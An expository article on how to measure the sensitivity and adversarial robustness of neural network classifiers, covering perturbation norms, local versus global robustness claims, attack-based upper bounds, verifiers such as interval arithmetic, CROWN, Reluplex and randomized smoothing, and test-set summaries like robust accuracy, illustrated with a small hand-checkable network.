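# Measuring the sensitivity and robustness of neural networks: single inputs and sets of inputs

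## What sensitivity and robustness mean, and for which inputs

A neural network classifier assigns each input to a class, such as a photograph to the object in it. It can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still change its answer when an input is altered by an amount too small to see. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, traces the subject to two independent discoveries. Biggio and colleagues showed that malicious changes at test time could get inputs past support vector machines and neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. Sensor noise also changes inputs, so the smallest change that flips a decision is worth knowing for any system that people rely on, even if nobody attacks it.

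Sensitivity is how much a network's output changes when its input changes a little, and robustness is whether the network's decision stays the same under such a change. An engineer can make a claim about either one for a single photograph, a test set, or every image the network could receive. A claim about every possible image is much stronger than a claim about a test set, which is in turn much stronger than a claim about one photograph in it.

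### Scores, labels and margins

A classifier computes a score Fᵢ(x) for each class i, where the input x is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses. The label f(x) is the class with the highest score. Many networks end with a softmax step, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one and that people can read as probabilities. Softmax does not change the order of the classes' scores.

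The margin is the lead of the winning class over its closest rival. If k = f(x) is the predicted class, then

m(x) = Fₖ(x) − max { Fⱼ(x) : j ≠ k }.

With two classes, the single number s(x) = F₁(x) − F₂(x) gives both the label (its sign) and the margin (its absolute value). Some papers call the margin "confidence", but *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses that word for the highest softmax probability. When the highest probability is 40 percent, the margin is small if the runner-up has 39 percent and large if the runner-up has 10 percent.

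### Which changes count

Robustness always refers to a perturbation set, the collection of changed versions of an input that someone has decided to consider. Most often this is a ball, meaning all points x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε for some distance d and radius ε. Two distances dominate:

- l2, the ordinary Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all coordinates i;
- l∞ ("l-infinity"), the largest change in any single coordinate: the maximum of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

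The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. Take a greyscale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an l∞ distance of 0.1 and an l2 distance of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both norms. An l∞ ball of radius 0.1 around the original image therefore includes the faint change to every pixel but excludes the single-pixel change, while an l2 ball of radius 1 does the opposite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification and adds that neither norm models human perception perfectly.

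Robustness can also be defined over sets of inputs other than balls. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes the search for an adversarial example through three constraints: the changed input must belong to a set of admissible inputs, lie close enough to the original under some measure, and make the network misbehave in a specified way. These constraints can describe rotations as well as pixel noise. The distinction matters in practice because robustness within an l_p ball (the family that includes l2 and l∞) need not extend to spatial transformations. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports this finding from Xiao and colleagues.

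### Output change and decision change

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, set out three conditions that other authors often run together. Each one concerns a given input x and all x′ within distance ε of it:

- the output moves by at most a fixed amount: ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ δ;
- the output moves at most in proportion to the input: ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · d(x, x′);
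- the decision holds: f(x′) = f(x).

The fixed-amount and proportional conditions limit sensitivity. Only the condition on the decision is robustness in the sense above. Casadio and colleagues call all three "robustness", and their condition on the decision requires the true label. The proportional condition implies the fixed-amount condition with δ = εL. The fixed-amount condition does not imply the proportional one, because it allows the output to jump by up to δ very close to x.

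The size of a change in output does not determine whether the decision changes, as two hypothetical images of handwritten digits from the same paper show. In both, a network gives an unclear digit a 51 percent probability of being a 7. In the first, a small perturbation raises this to 91 percent. The output changes a lot but the label is still 7, so if other small perturbations have similar effects, the network is sensitive yet robust at this input. In the second, the probability falls to 49 percent, and the label changes to 9 even though the output has barely changed.

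The margin explains the difference. If every score changes by less than half the margin, the highest-scoring class stays the same, because its score falls by less than m(x)/2 and its rival's rises by less than m(x)/2. Low sensitivity and a large enough margin therefore together give robustness. In the example, if 9 has all of the remaining 49 percent, the margin is two percentage points, and the two classes tie if the leader loses one point and 9 gains one.

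Casadio and colleagues found a similar gap in trained networks. They ran a verifier (a program that tries to prove a condition for all points of a ball) on small networks, using 200 test images from FASHION MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pictures of clothing, with ε = 0.1 in l∞. One network was trained with a penalty on disproportionate output changes. Its output stayed within the permitted change of 10 for all the images, on scores limited to the range from −100 to 100, but the decision condition held for only 34 percent of them. That condition requires the true label, so misclassified images count as failures. However, a wider network with the same training classified 86.6 percent of the test set correctly, so misclassification probably explains only a small part of the gap.

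Casadio and colleagues conclude that it is best to avoid conditions on the class, since a borderline image perhaps ought to change class under a small perturbation. That is reasonable when a later step or a human reader uses the scores. But if a machine decides whether to brake from the label alone, small perturbations must not change the label.

Robustness is also different from correctness. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can be robust at x while being confidently wrong there, in which case it stays wrong throughout the ball. Some authors build correctness into the definition by comparing f(x′) with the true label y instead of with f(x). Every misclassified input then counts as a failure even without a perturbation, so the robust error rate in *From Approximation to Emergence* can never be lower than the ordinary error rate.

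Finally, a network can be robust without anyone being able to prove it. A certificate is a proof that the decision is constant within a stated radius of an input, and the lack of one is not evidence that a network is weak. Brau and colleagues note that heavy data augmentation, which means training on many altered copies of the data, may produce a network that is hard to fool but whose robustness can't be proved. They also note that a linear classifier is easy to certify, because the distance from an input to the decision boundary has an exact formula, but that the certified radii are tiny when the margins are small.

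### Five kinds of claim

R(x, ε) means that f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. A robustness claim consists of R(x, ε) and the inputs x for which it is supposed to hold. In the table, α is the share of failures allowed under the claim.

| What the claim covers | Formula | Quantifier in words |
|---|---|---|
| One given input x₀ | R(x₀, ε) | for this x |
| A fixed list x₁, …, xₙ | (number of i with R(xᵢ, ε)) / n ≥ 1 − α | for a share of the listed x |
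| An input X drawn at random from a distribution D | P( R(X, ε) ) ≥ 1 − α | for a share of the x that D produces |
| A region A | R(x, ε) for all x in A | for all x in A |
| Every input | R(x, ε) for all x | for all x |

Local robustness is a claim about one given input, and most verification research still addresses it, according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). For a list of inputs, α = 0 means that every input passes. Brau and colleagues use the random-input form for what they call robust accuracy, the probability that the network is both correct and robust at a random input.

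Region claims often take a slightly different form. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) defines a robustness property as a pair (I, K), which holds if the network assigns class K to every point of the region I. If I is the ball of radius ε around x₀ and K is the label of x₀, this is the one-input claim. If I is larger, the property implies R(x, ε) for each x whose ε-ball lies entirely inside I, but not for points near the edge.

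The every-input claim is that f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Because the claim is about pairs, Athavale and colleagues class it as a hyperproperty, which is a property that relates several runs of the network. Local robustness, by contrast, fixes one input and varies only the other.

The every-input claim implies the claim for any region, list or given input, and it implies the random-input claim with α = 0 for every distribution. A claim about a region A implies the claim for every input and list inside A, and it implies a random-input claim in which 1 − α is the probability that X falls in A. A list claim with α = 0 holds for every input on the list. When α is above 0, neither the list's pass rate nor a random-input claim is enough to determine whether a particular input passes. The list claim and the random-input claim don't imply each other without an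 assumption about how the list was chosen.

Upwards, almost nothing follows. A one-input claim does extend a little way: if R(x₀, ε) holds, then R(x, ε/2) holds for every x within ε/2 of x₀, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Further than that the claim does not reach. A classifier with a single input variable from Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, makes the point well. Its five training points are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 with label 1. The trained model switches label at about 0.6946, so the closest training point, 0.7, lies about 0.0054 from the boundary. Set ε = 0.005:

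- the claim holds at the input 0.7;
- it holds for the whole list of training points;
- it holds throughout the region from 0.7 to 1;
- if inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, it holds for a random input with probability 0.99;
- it fails for "every input", since at 0.6946 a change far smaller than 0.005 flips the label.

Izza and Marques-Silva prove that the every-input claim fails for any classifier on real-valued inputs that uses more than one label. (Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, allows an exception for artificial functions whose scores tie across a whole strip, where they may take either label.) Izza and Marques-Silva also argue that no classifier declared locally robust can actually be so. That conclusion confuses robustness at a single input with robustness at every input. The failure at 0.6946 makes the every-input claim false, but R(0.7, 0.005) is still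 true.

A certificate for one photograph gives no information about another unless the two are nearly identical. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) notes that robustness on a set of neighbourhoods does not imply robustness on unseen ones, and that a finite set cannot practically cover a high-dimensional input space. But no useful classifier can meet the simplest robustness requirement on all inputs. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore propose a probabilistic requirement. They draw both x and x′ at random and require that, with high probability among pairs that lie close together, the distance between the outputs is at most a constant multiple of the distance between the inputs.

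This weakens the requirement in two ways. The random-input claim in the table makes only x random and still requires the decision to stay the same under every change in the ball. In the version of Mangal and colleagues, the change is random too. The clothing and traffic-sign experiments of Casadio and colleagues show how much that can matter. Randomly drawn changes met two of their conditions in 100 percent and over 98 percent of cases, while the verifier succeeded on at most 1.5 percent of images for networks with ordinary training. The networks differed in size, so the comparison is rough, but Casadio and colleagues also call the sampling figures deceptively high.

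Papers use "global" robustness to mean different things, so the formula and its quantifier are a more reliable guide to a paper's claim than the name. Wang and colleagues find no agreed definition. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), a study of traffic-sign recognition, defines global robustness as the expected safe radius over a test dataset, which covers only a finite list of inputs. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) defines it as a measure over the data distribution. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) applies the term to all inputs, but lets the network abstain on some.

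### A network small enough to check by hand

One small network is worth keeping in mind, because each kind of measure takes a definite value on it and the values differ. Its input is a single number x, uniform on the interval [0, 1], so the probability that x falls in a given part of the interval is the length of that part. Its score is

- s(x) = −1 for x ≤ 0.49,
- s(x) = 100 · (x − 0.5) for x between 0.49 and 0.51,
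- s(x) = +1 for x ≥ 0.51.

The label is positive if s(x) ≥ 0 and negative otherwise. A network with two hidden units can compute s(x) = −1 + 100 · ReLU(x − 0.49) − 100 · ReLU(x − 0.51). ReLU(z), the most common building block of such networks, is z for positive z and 0 otherwise.

The decision boundary is at x = 0.5. The robustness radius of an input is its distance to the nearest point with a different label or, where no single point is nearest, the limit of such distances. Here it is

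r(x) = |x − 0.5|.

At x = 0.3 the radius is 0.2, because every smaller change keeps the negative label and increasing x to 0.5 flips it. A larger change does not always flip the label. For example, the point 0 is 0.3 away and is also labeled negative. In one place, Wang and colleagues write the condition as if every perturbation beyond the radius changed the label, but the definition implies only that at least one does. Often many points beyond the radius have the same label as x.

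## Measures at a single input

Knowing the robustness radius r(x) would settle the claim R(x, ε) for every ε, because the claim holds below the radius and fails above it. For the small network above, a formula gives the radius, which is 0.3 at x = 0.2. Large networks have no such formula, so people compute easier measures: the size of the gradient at x, the share of random perturbations that change the decision, or a certified radius, which is a distance within which the decision has been proved not to change. These measures can differ greatly at the same input, and only the certified radius gives a guarantee for the worst case.

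### Successful attacks bound the radius from above

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes the search for an adversarial example as the problem of minimizing ‖x′ − x‖ while making the network give x′ a different label from x. The problem is non-convex, so a search can get stuck far from the best answer, and attack programs only approximate the solution. A typical attack computes the gradient of the scores with respect to the input, takes a small step in the direction that favours a rival class, moves the result back into the permitted ball if the step went outside it, and repeats.

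If x′ has a different label from x, then r(x) ≤ d(x, x′). For example, if an attack on x = 0.2 finds a different label at 0.56, the radius is at most 0.36. The attacker can then lower this bound towards 0.3 by trying points between 0.2 and 0.56.

A failed attack proves nothing about the radius. At x = 0.2 the score is flat, so an attack that follows the gradient never leaves its starting point, even though the label changes 0.3 away. Researchers call it gradient masking when a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of the defences at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, relied on this effect. Such a defence looks strong until someone designs an attack that works around the masking.

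### Verifiers bound the radius from below

Ruling out every attack within some distance requires a lower bound on the radius. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines this lower bound as a distance within which no perturbation changes the label. The certified radius is such a bound. If a verifier certifies a radius of 0.28 at x = 0.2 and an attack succeeds at distance 0.36, then r(0.2) lies between 0.28 and 0.36. With several verifiers and attacks, one keeps the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound.

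Many verifiers use bound propagation. They start with the range of values that each input coordinate can take inside the ball and compute, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the decision is constant over the ball.

The simplest version, interval arithmetic, keeps only a minimum and a maximum for each unit. The resulting bounds can be loose, as the running example s(x) = −1 + 100 · ReLU(x − 0.49) − 100 · ReLU(x − 0.51) shows. For x = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the input lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the first unit's output between 0.21 and 0.41, and the second's between 0.19 and 0.39. The lower bound on the score is therefore −1 + 100 · 0.21 − 100 · 0.39 = −19, so the verifier can't certify the positive label, even though the score is 1 over the whole ball. The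 bound combines the smallest value of the first unit with the largest value of the second, which can't occur together because both units depend on the same x.

At x = 0.8, interval arithmetic certifies a radius of only 0.005, one sixtieth of the true radius of 0.3. At x = 0.2, which has the same true radius, one unit is zero throughout the ball and interval arithmetic certifies every ε below 0.3. A certified radius therefore depends on the verifier and the network's internal layout as well as its decisions.

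Keeping linear expressions in x instead of plain intervals removes the problem. At x = 0.8 both units are active for every ε up to 0.29, so the score is −1 + 100(x − 0.49) − 100(x − 0.51), which simplifies to 1 because the terms in x cancel. CROWN, a widely used family of verifiers, propagates linear inequalities of this kind. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) places CROWN between interval methods, which are faster but give looser bounds, and semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices. Semidefinite programming gives the tightest bounds of the methods compared there, but it takes much more computation and needs further approximations to handle large models.

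Maleki and colleagues measured the benefit of combining two verifiers on a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At most 48 percent of the inputs could be robust at the chosen ε. A linear-programming verifier certified 14 percent of the inputs and a semidefinite one 22 percent. They then ran the linear-programming verifier on every input and the semidefinite one only on the inputs left uncertified. This certified 36 percent and took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the semidefinite verifier alone. In theory the semidefinite verifier, which is tighter, should have certified every input that the linear-programming one did, but it often failed to converge. The remaining 12 percent of inputs were neither certified as robust nor shown not to be.

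### Exact verification and its cost

The methods above are incomplete, meaning that they may fail to certify a robust input. A complete verifier treats each ReLU exactly, so it always reaches an answer given enough time. For inputs x within ε of 0.8, with ε between 0.29 and 0.3, the unit ReLU(x − 0.51) may be on or off. The score is 1 if the unit is on and 100(x − 0.5) if it is off, which is still positive because x stays above 0.5. Checking the two cases separately proves that the decision is constant for every ε below 0.3.

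With n such units there can be 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Their verifier, Reluplex, is a constraint solver that represents each ReLU by one variable for its input and another for its output. It searches for values that satisfy the network's equations and violate the desired property. It temporarily allows variables to violate their bounds or the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into an on case and an off case only when repairs don't suffice. A solution is a counterexample, and if none exists the property holds.

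Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and that small perturbations of certain inputs do not change the advice.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same problem as linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode a unit y = ReLU(z), whose input z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, as

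y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve but gives only a lower bound on the radius. The solver can search for the nearest point with a different label, or check whether one exists within a fixed distance ε. A binary search over ε then approximates the radius.

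Most of the speed comes from avoiding case splits. If bound propagation shows that z is always positive or always negative within the ball, the unit needs no variable a. On a digit classifier with ε = 0.1 in l∞, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, compared with 58 seconds when they computed the bounds over all valid images instead of over the ball. For one MNIST classifier, they found adversarial examples for 4.38 percent of the test images at this ε and certified all the others.

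They also verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, object that networks of this size were verifiable only when training had limited the functions they could represent. Exact answers are therefore realistic for small networks and for larger ones trained to be easier to verify. Maleki and colleagues still describe the worst-case computation as exponential in the size of the network.

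*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, a method that works outwards from the input x. Its lower bound on the radius improves at each step, so a user who runs out of time still has a valid certificate. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs corresponds to a region with flat sides on which the network is linear. GeoCert computes the distance from x to each side of the region around it, crosses the nearest one, adds the sides of the new region to its list, and continues until the nearest side on the list belongs to the decision boundary. From x = 0.2, the nearest bend in the score is at 0.49, which proves a radius of at least 0.29. GeoCert then reaches the decision boundary at 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.3.

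### The size of the gradient

The Jacobian of a network at x is the table of partial derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ. Its norm, often the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures how strongly the scores change when x changes very slightly. This is a measure of sensitivity in the strict sense, and it takes little computation because the software that trains the network already computes derivatives.

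The best-known finding about the Jacobian norm comes from *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak et al., 2018), which compared thousands of image classifiers. Networks with smaller norms tended to generalize better, meaning that their accuracy carried over better from training data to new data. Training on random labels, which harms generalization, went with larger norms, and data augmentation went with smaller ones. The norm is therefore useful for comparing networks, but its correlation with accuracy doesn't establish a safe distance for any input.

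The gradient at a point describes only the region immediately around it, and the boundary may lie outside that region. In the running example, the derivative is 0 at both x = 0.2 and x = 0.489, although the radii are 0.3 and 0.011 respectively. At x = 0.495, the derivative is 100.

A guarantee needs the largest gradient anywhere in a ball around x. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, shows how work on certified robustness uses that quantity. Let g(x) = Fₖ(x) − Fⱼ(x) be the lead of the predicted class k over a rival j. By the mean value theorem, there is a point z between x and x + δ at which

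g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∇g(z) · δ.

Hölder's inequality limits the last term to ‖∇g(z)‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An l2 perturbation therefore goes with the l2 norm of the gradient, and an l∞ perturbation with the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values. If L is the largest gradient norm in the ball of radius R, the lead cannot disappear as long as

‖δ‖_p < min { g(x)/L, R }.

Taking the smallest such bound over all rivals gives a certified radius. Weng and colleagues extend the argument to ReLU networks, whose scores have kinks, by using one-sided derivatives. (A value of L that holds for all inputs is a global Lipschitz constant, which gives certificates everywhere but usually looser ones.)

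The certified radius depends on the choice of R. At x = 0.2 the lead is 1. With R = 0.29, the score is flat throughout the ball and the certified radius is 0.29. With R = 0.35, the ball includes the steep part, so L = 100 and the certified radius falls to 0.01. Both are correct lower bounds on the true radius, 0.3.

### CLEVER: an estimated bound

Finding L exactly is intractable for general networks, as Cohen and colleagues note, so Weng and colleagues proposed a score that estimates it from samples, called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). CLEVER draws batches of random points in the ball around x, computes the gradient norm of g at each point, and records the largest norm in each batch. It then fits these maxima with a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, and uses the fitted limit as L. The score is g(x)/L, capped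 at R because the estimate of L may not apply outside the ball (*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, 2018, the documentation of a software library for testing models).

CLEVER works on networks far too large for exact verification and does not depend on any particular attack. But Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If the samples miss the places where the gradient is large, the estimate of L is too small and the score is too high.

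Goodfellow's counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding each input to one of 255 levels per unit interval. The network's outputs hardly change, but its gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients look like those of a constant function. CLEVER applies only to functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. Samples are less likely to land on narrower ramps. He added that rounding in computer arithmetic can have the same effect by accident, and that the user gets a good score without warning.

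Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for network designers, who know what the network does to its input. A designer who knows about the staircase can treat it as the identity function when computing gradients, because its output is almost equal to its input. The researchers tested this on a 121-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by adding steps that mask gradients. These steps did not inflate the average l2 score against the runner-up class, which was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 when the images were reduced to 3 bits per colour channel, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

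The reply applies to masking steps that the evaluator knows about and can remove, but it does not turn the estimate into a bound. Suppose the ramp in the running example has a width of 0.0000002 instead of 0.02, still centred on 0.5. The radius at x = 0.2 remains 0.3. With R = 0.35, a set of 20,000 uniform samples misses the ramp more than 99 percent of the time. When it misses, every sampled gradient is zero and the score equals the cap of 0.35, which is larger than the true radius. There is no separate masking step to remove in this case.

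Weng and colleagues also note that their average scores are below the distances at which a strong attack succeeded. On the ImageNet network, for example, the attack needed an average distance of 0.206 against the runner-up class. This comparison can reveal a score that is much too high, but it can't confirm a lower bound, because the true radius may be smaller than both numbers. CLEVER is reasonable for ranking networks or choosing which inputs to examine more closely, but it should not be used as a certificate in a safety argument.

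### The share of random changes that flip the decision

Many disturbances, such as sensor noise, are not chosen by an adversary, and for these it may be more relevant to measure how often a random perturbation changes the decision. Suppose the input is x = 0.2, the noise is uniform between −0.4 and 0.4, and the score keeps its endpoint values outside the interval from 0 to 1. The noisy input then lies between −0.2 and 0.6, and the label changes when it reaches 0.5. Noise therefore changes the label with probability 0.1/0.8, or 12.5 percent, while an adversary who can move the input by 0.4 can always change it.

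At ε = 0.4 the network is not robust at this input in the worst-case sense, but it keeps its decision with probability 87.5 percent. The probability of failure is zero for noise of up to 0.3 in either direction. For larger noise, it depends on the noise distribution, so a probabilistic claim must include the distribution, just as a worst-case claim must include the norm.

The gap between random and worst-case changes grows with the number of input dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier takes images of 784 pixels, and each pixel receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The typical l2 length of the noise is 28σ, because the square root of 784 is 28. But only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can change the label, and its standard deviation is σ. Even when the typical length of the noise is ten times the robustness radius, the noise changes the label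 only about 0.26 percent of the time. This helps explain why Casadio and colleagues found their sampled success rates deceptively high.

A simple way to estimate the failure probability is to draw n random perturbations and count how many change the decision. If none do, the failure probability is at most about 6.9/n with 99.9 percent confidence, which is about 0.12 percent for 6,000 samples. Measuring rare failures therefore takes very many samples. Webb and colleagues (2019) proposed a more efficient statistical technique for estimating the probability of rare failures, but according to Cohen and colleagues it appears to lack formal high-probability guarantees. RoMA, a method by Levy and Katz (2021), fits a normal distribution to the scores of an incorrect class under random perturbations, transforming the scores first if necessary. Its estimate depends on how well that distribution fits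 in the far tail, where there are few or no samples.

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, use the size of the output changes as well as the labels. Their perturbations are random rotations, shifts, and changes of brightness or contrast. Let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities at x, and Z the largest change in any class probability after a random transformation. The decision can change only if Z ≥ d, by the half-margin argument from the previous section. For every t > 0,

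P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td).

The expectation on the right is unknown, so the method estimates it from 200 random transformations and chooses the t that gives the smallest bound. A sample average can be too low if the sample misses rare large changes, so the method repeats the calculation 30 times, keeps the largest result and divides it by 0.9. The theorem that limits the remaining risk of an underestimate assumes that exp(tZ) has a right-skewed distribution with a standard deviation about as large as its mean, an assumption that simple counting does not need. For small images, the computation took between 30 seconds and about half an hour per input.

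### Randomized smoothing

Random noise can also lead to a worst-case certificate, though for a different classifier. Randomized smoothing starts with any base classifier f and defines a smoothed classifier g, whose label at x is the class that f returns most often when normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate. Since g depends on an average over a wide area, a small shift of x can change the vote only slowly. Cohen and colleagues turn this into an l2 certificate as follows:

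1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies of x (they use 100) and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on a large number of fresh noisy copies (100,000) and count how often the candidate wins.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of the candidate. The bound is too high with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.
4. If p is one half or less, give no certificate. Otherwise, certify the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

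Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Step 2 uses fresh copies because the copies that selected the candidate are biased in its favour.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius about 1.16. A count of roughly 99,100 out of 100,000 would be enough for that p. To see where the formula comes from, shift x by δ and ask how far the candidate's probability can fall. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible base classifier is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the probability after the shift is

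Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

In the example, a shift of length 0.5 can lower the candidate's probability from 99 percent to about 91 percent at worst, and a shift of 1.16 can lower it to 50 percent, where the candidate may lose its majority. If p is all we know about f, we cannot certify a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier fails beyond 1.16.

The method makes no assumption about the architecture of f, so it could certify ImageNet classifiers when other methods could not. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p is only about 0.99993 and the radius about 3.8σ. Increasing σ allows larger radii but obscures the image more. On ImageNet, the ordinary accuracy of g fell from 67 percent with σ = 0.25 to 44 percent with σ = 1. The 0.1 percent risk of a false certificate applies to each input separately,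 so a claim about many certified inputs must account for the combined risk.

The certificate applies to g, not to f, so certifying g guarantees nothing about a system that runs f. In the running example, the robustness radii of f and g happen to agree. At x = 0.2 with σ = 0.5, the negative label has probability Φ(0.6), about 73 percent, and the formula gives exactly 0.3. If the base classifier also returns the positive label on a thin strip from 0.25 to 0.251, the robustness radius of f at x = 0.2 drops to 0.05. The strip contains less than 0.1 percent of the noisy copies, so the exact probability hardly changes and the radius for g is still about 0.299.

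Using g means running f on several noisy copies of the input for every decision. In practice, g must also be able to abstain when the vote is close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 copies. The classifier abstained on 12 percent of the images with 100 copies and on 1 percent with 10,000. An adversary can move inputs to points where the vote is nearly tied, which forces frequent abstentions without breaking the certificate.

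## Measures over a fixed list of inputs

A test set of 10,000 images has 10,000 robustness radii. People usually summarize them as the share of images that the network still classifies correctly at one chosen ε, and sometimes as an average radius. Which of two networks ranks as more robust can depend on the summary.

### Robust accuracy

For test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with true labels y₁, …, yₙ, the robust accuracy at ε is

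RA(ε) = (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and R(xᵢ, ε)) / n.

Robust accuracy can rarely be computed exactly for large networks, so evaluators use attacks and verifiers to bound it from both sides. The upper bound is accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and an attack fails to flip. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies at ε. Suppose a network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 images, an attack flips another 300, and a verifier certifies 550 of the remaining 650. The robust accuracy is then between 55 and 65 percent, with 100 images undecided.

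The upper figure can depend heavily on the attack. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, compared attacks on LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, with ε = 20 in l∞ on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Their own attack uses a linear program to find the nearest point where the runner-up class ties with the top class, searching only the region around x on which the network is linear. It found adversarial examples for 7.15 percent of the test images. An older attack built on a general-purpose optimizer found them for 1.32 percent, and a single-step gradient attack for 0.01 percent. Even 7.15 percent is a lower bound on the true share, because the linear program ignores points outside the region and all classes other than the runner-up.

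An evaluation is especially unreliable when it uses the same attack that the developers trained the network against. Bastani and colleagues continued training LeNet on adversarial examples from the older attack. The share of vulnerable images fell by a quarter when measured with that attack, from 1.32 to 0.99 percent, but only from 7.15 to 6.97 percent when measured with the linear program. Training on examples from the linear program instead reduced the share to 1.12 percent under the older attack and 5.03 percent under the linear program.

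### Mean radius, adversarial frequency and adversarial severity

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, summarize robustness by the average distance to the decision boundary. On a list, this is

mean radius = (r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ)) / n.

The mean radius over a list of inputs differs from the margin of a support vector machine, which is the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary. Every input on the list passes at any ε below the smallest radius. The same isn't true of the mean, because a few very large radii can outweigh many tiny ones.

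The mean radius also does not depend on the true labels. A network that gives every input the same label has infinite radii because no perturbation changes its decision, but its accuracy is poor. A classifier can be perfectly accurate and still have small radii. Fawzi and colleagues describe 25-pixel images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. They add a small amount a to every pixel of the vertical-line images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that sums the pixels separates the two classes perfectly, but the l2 radius of every image is only 5a, or 0.05 when a = 0.01.

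Bastani and colleagues propose two measures that focus on the inputs that fail at a chosen ε. They define them for random inputs and estimate them on a test set as follows:

- adversarial frequency: φ(ε) = (number of i with r(xᵢ) ≤ ε) / n;
- adversarial severity: μ(ε) = the average of r(xᵢ) over the inputs with r(xᵢ) ≤ ε.

If the network classifies every test input correctly, the frequency is one minus the robust accuracy, apart from inputs whose radius is exactly ε.

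The small network has its boundary at 0.5. In a list of 1,000 evenly spaced inputs from 0.0005 to 0.9995, 100 lie within ε = 0.05 of the boundary, so the frequency is 0.10. The distances of these 100 inputs from the boundary range from 0.0005 to 0.0495, and their average, 0.025, is the severity. The mean radius over the whole list is 0.25.

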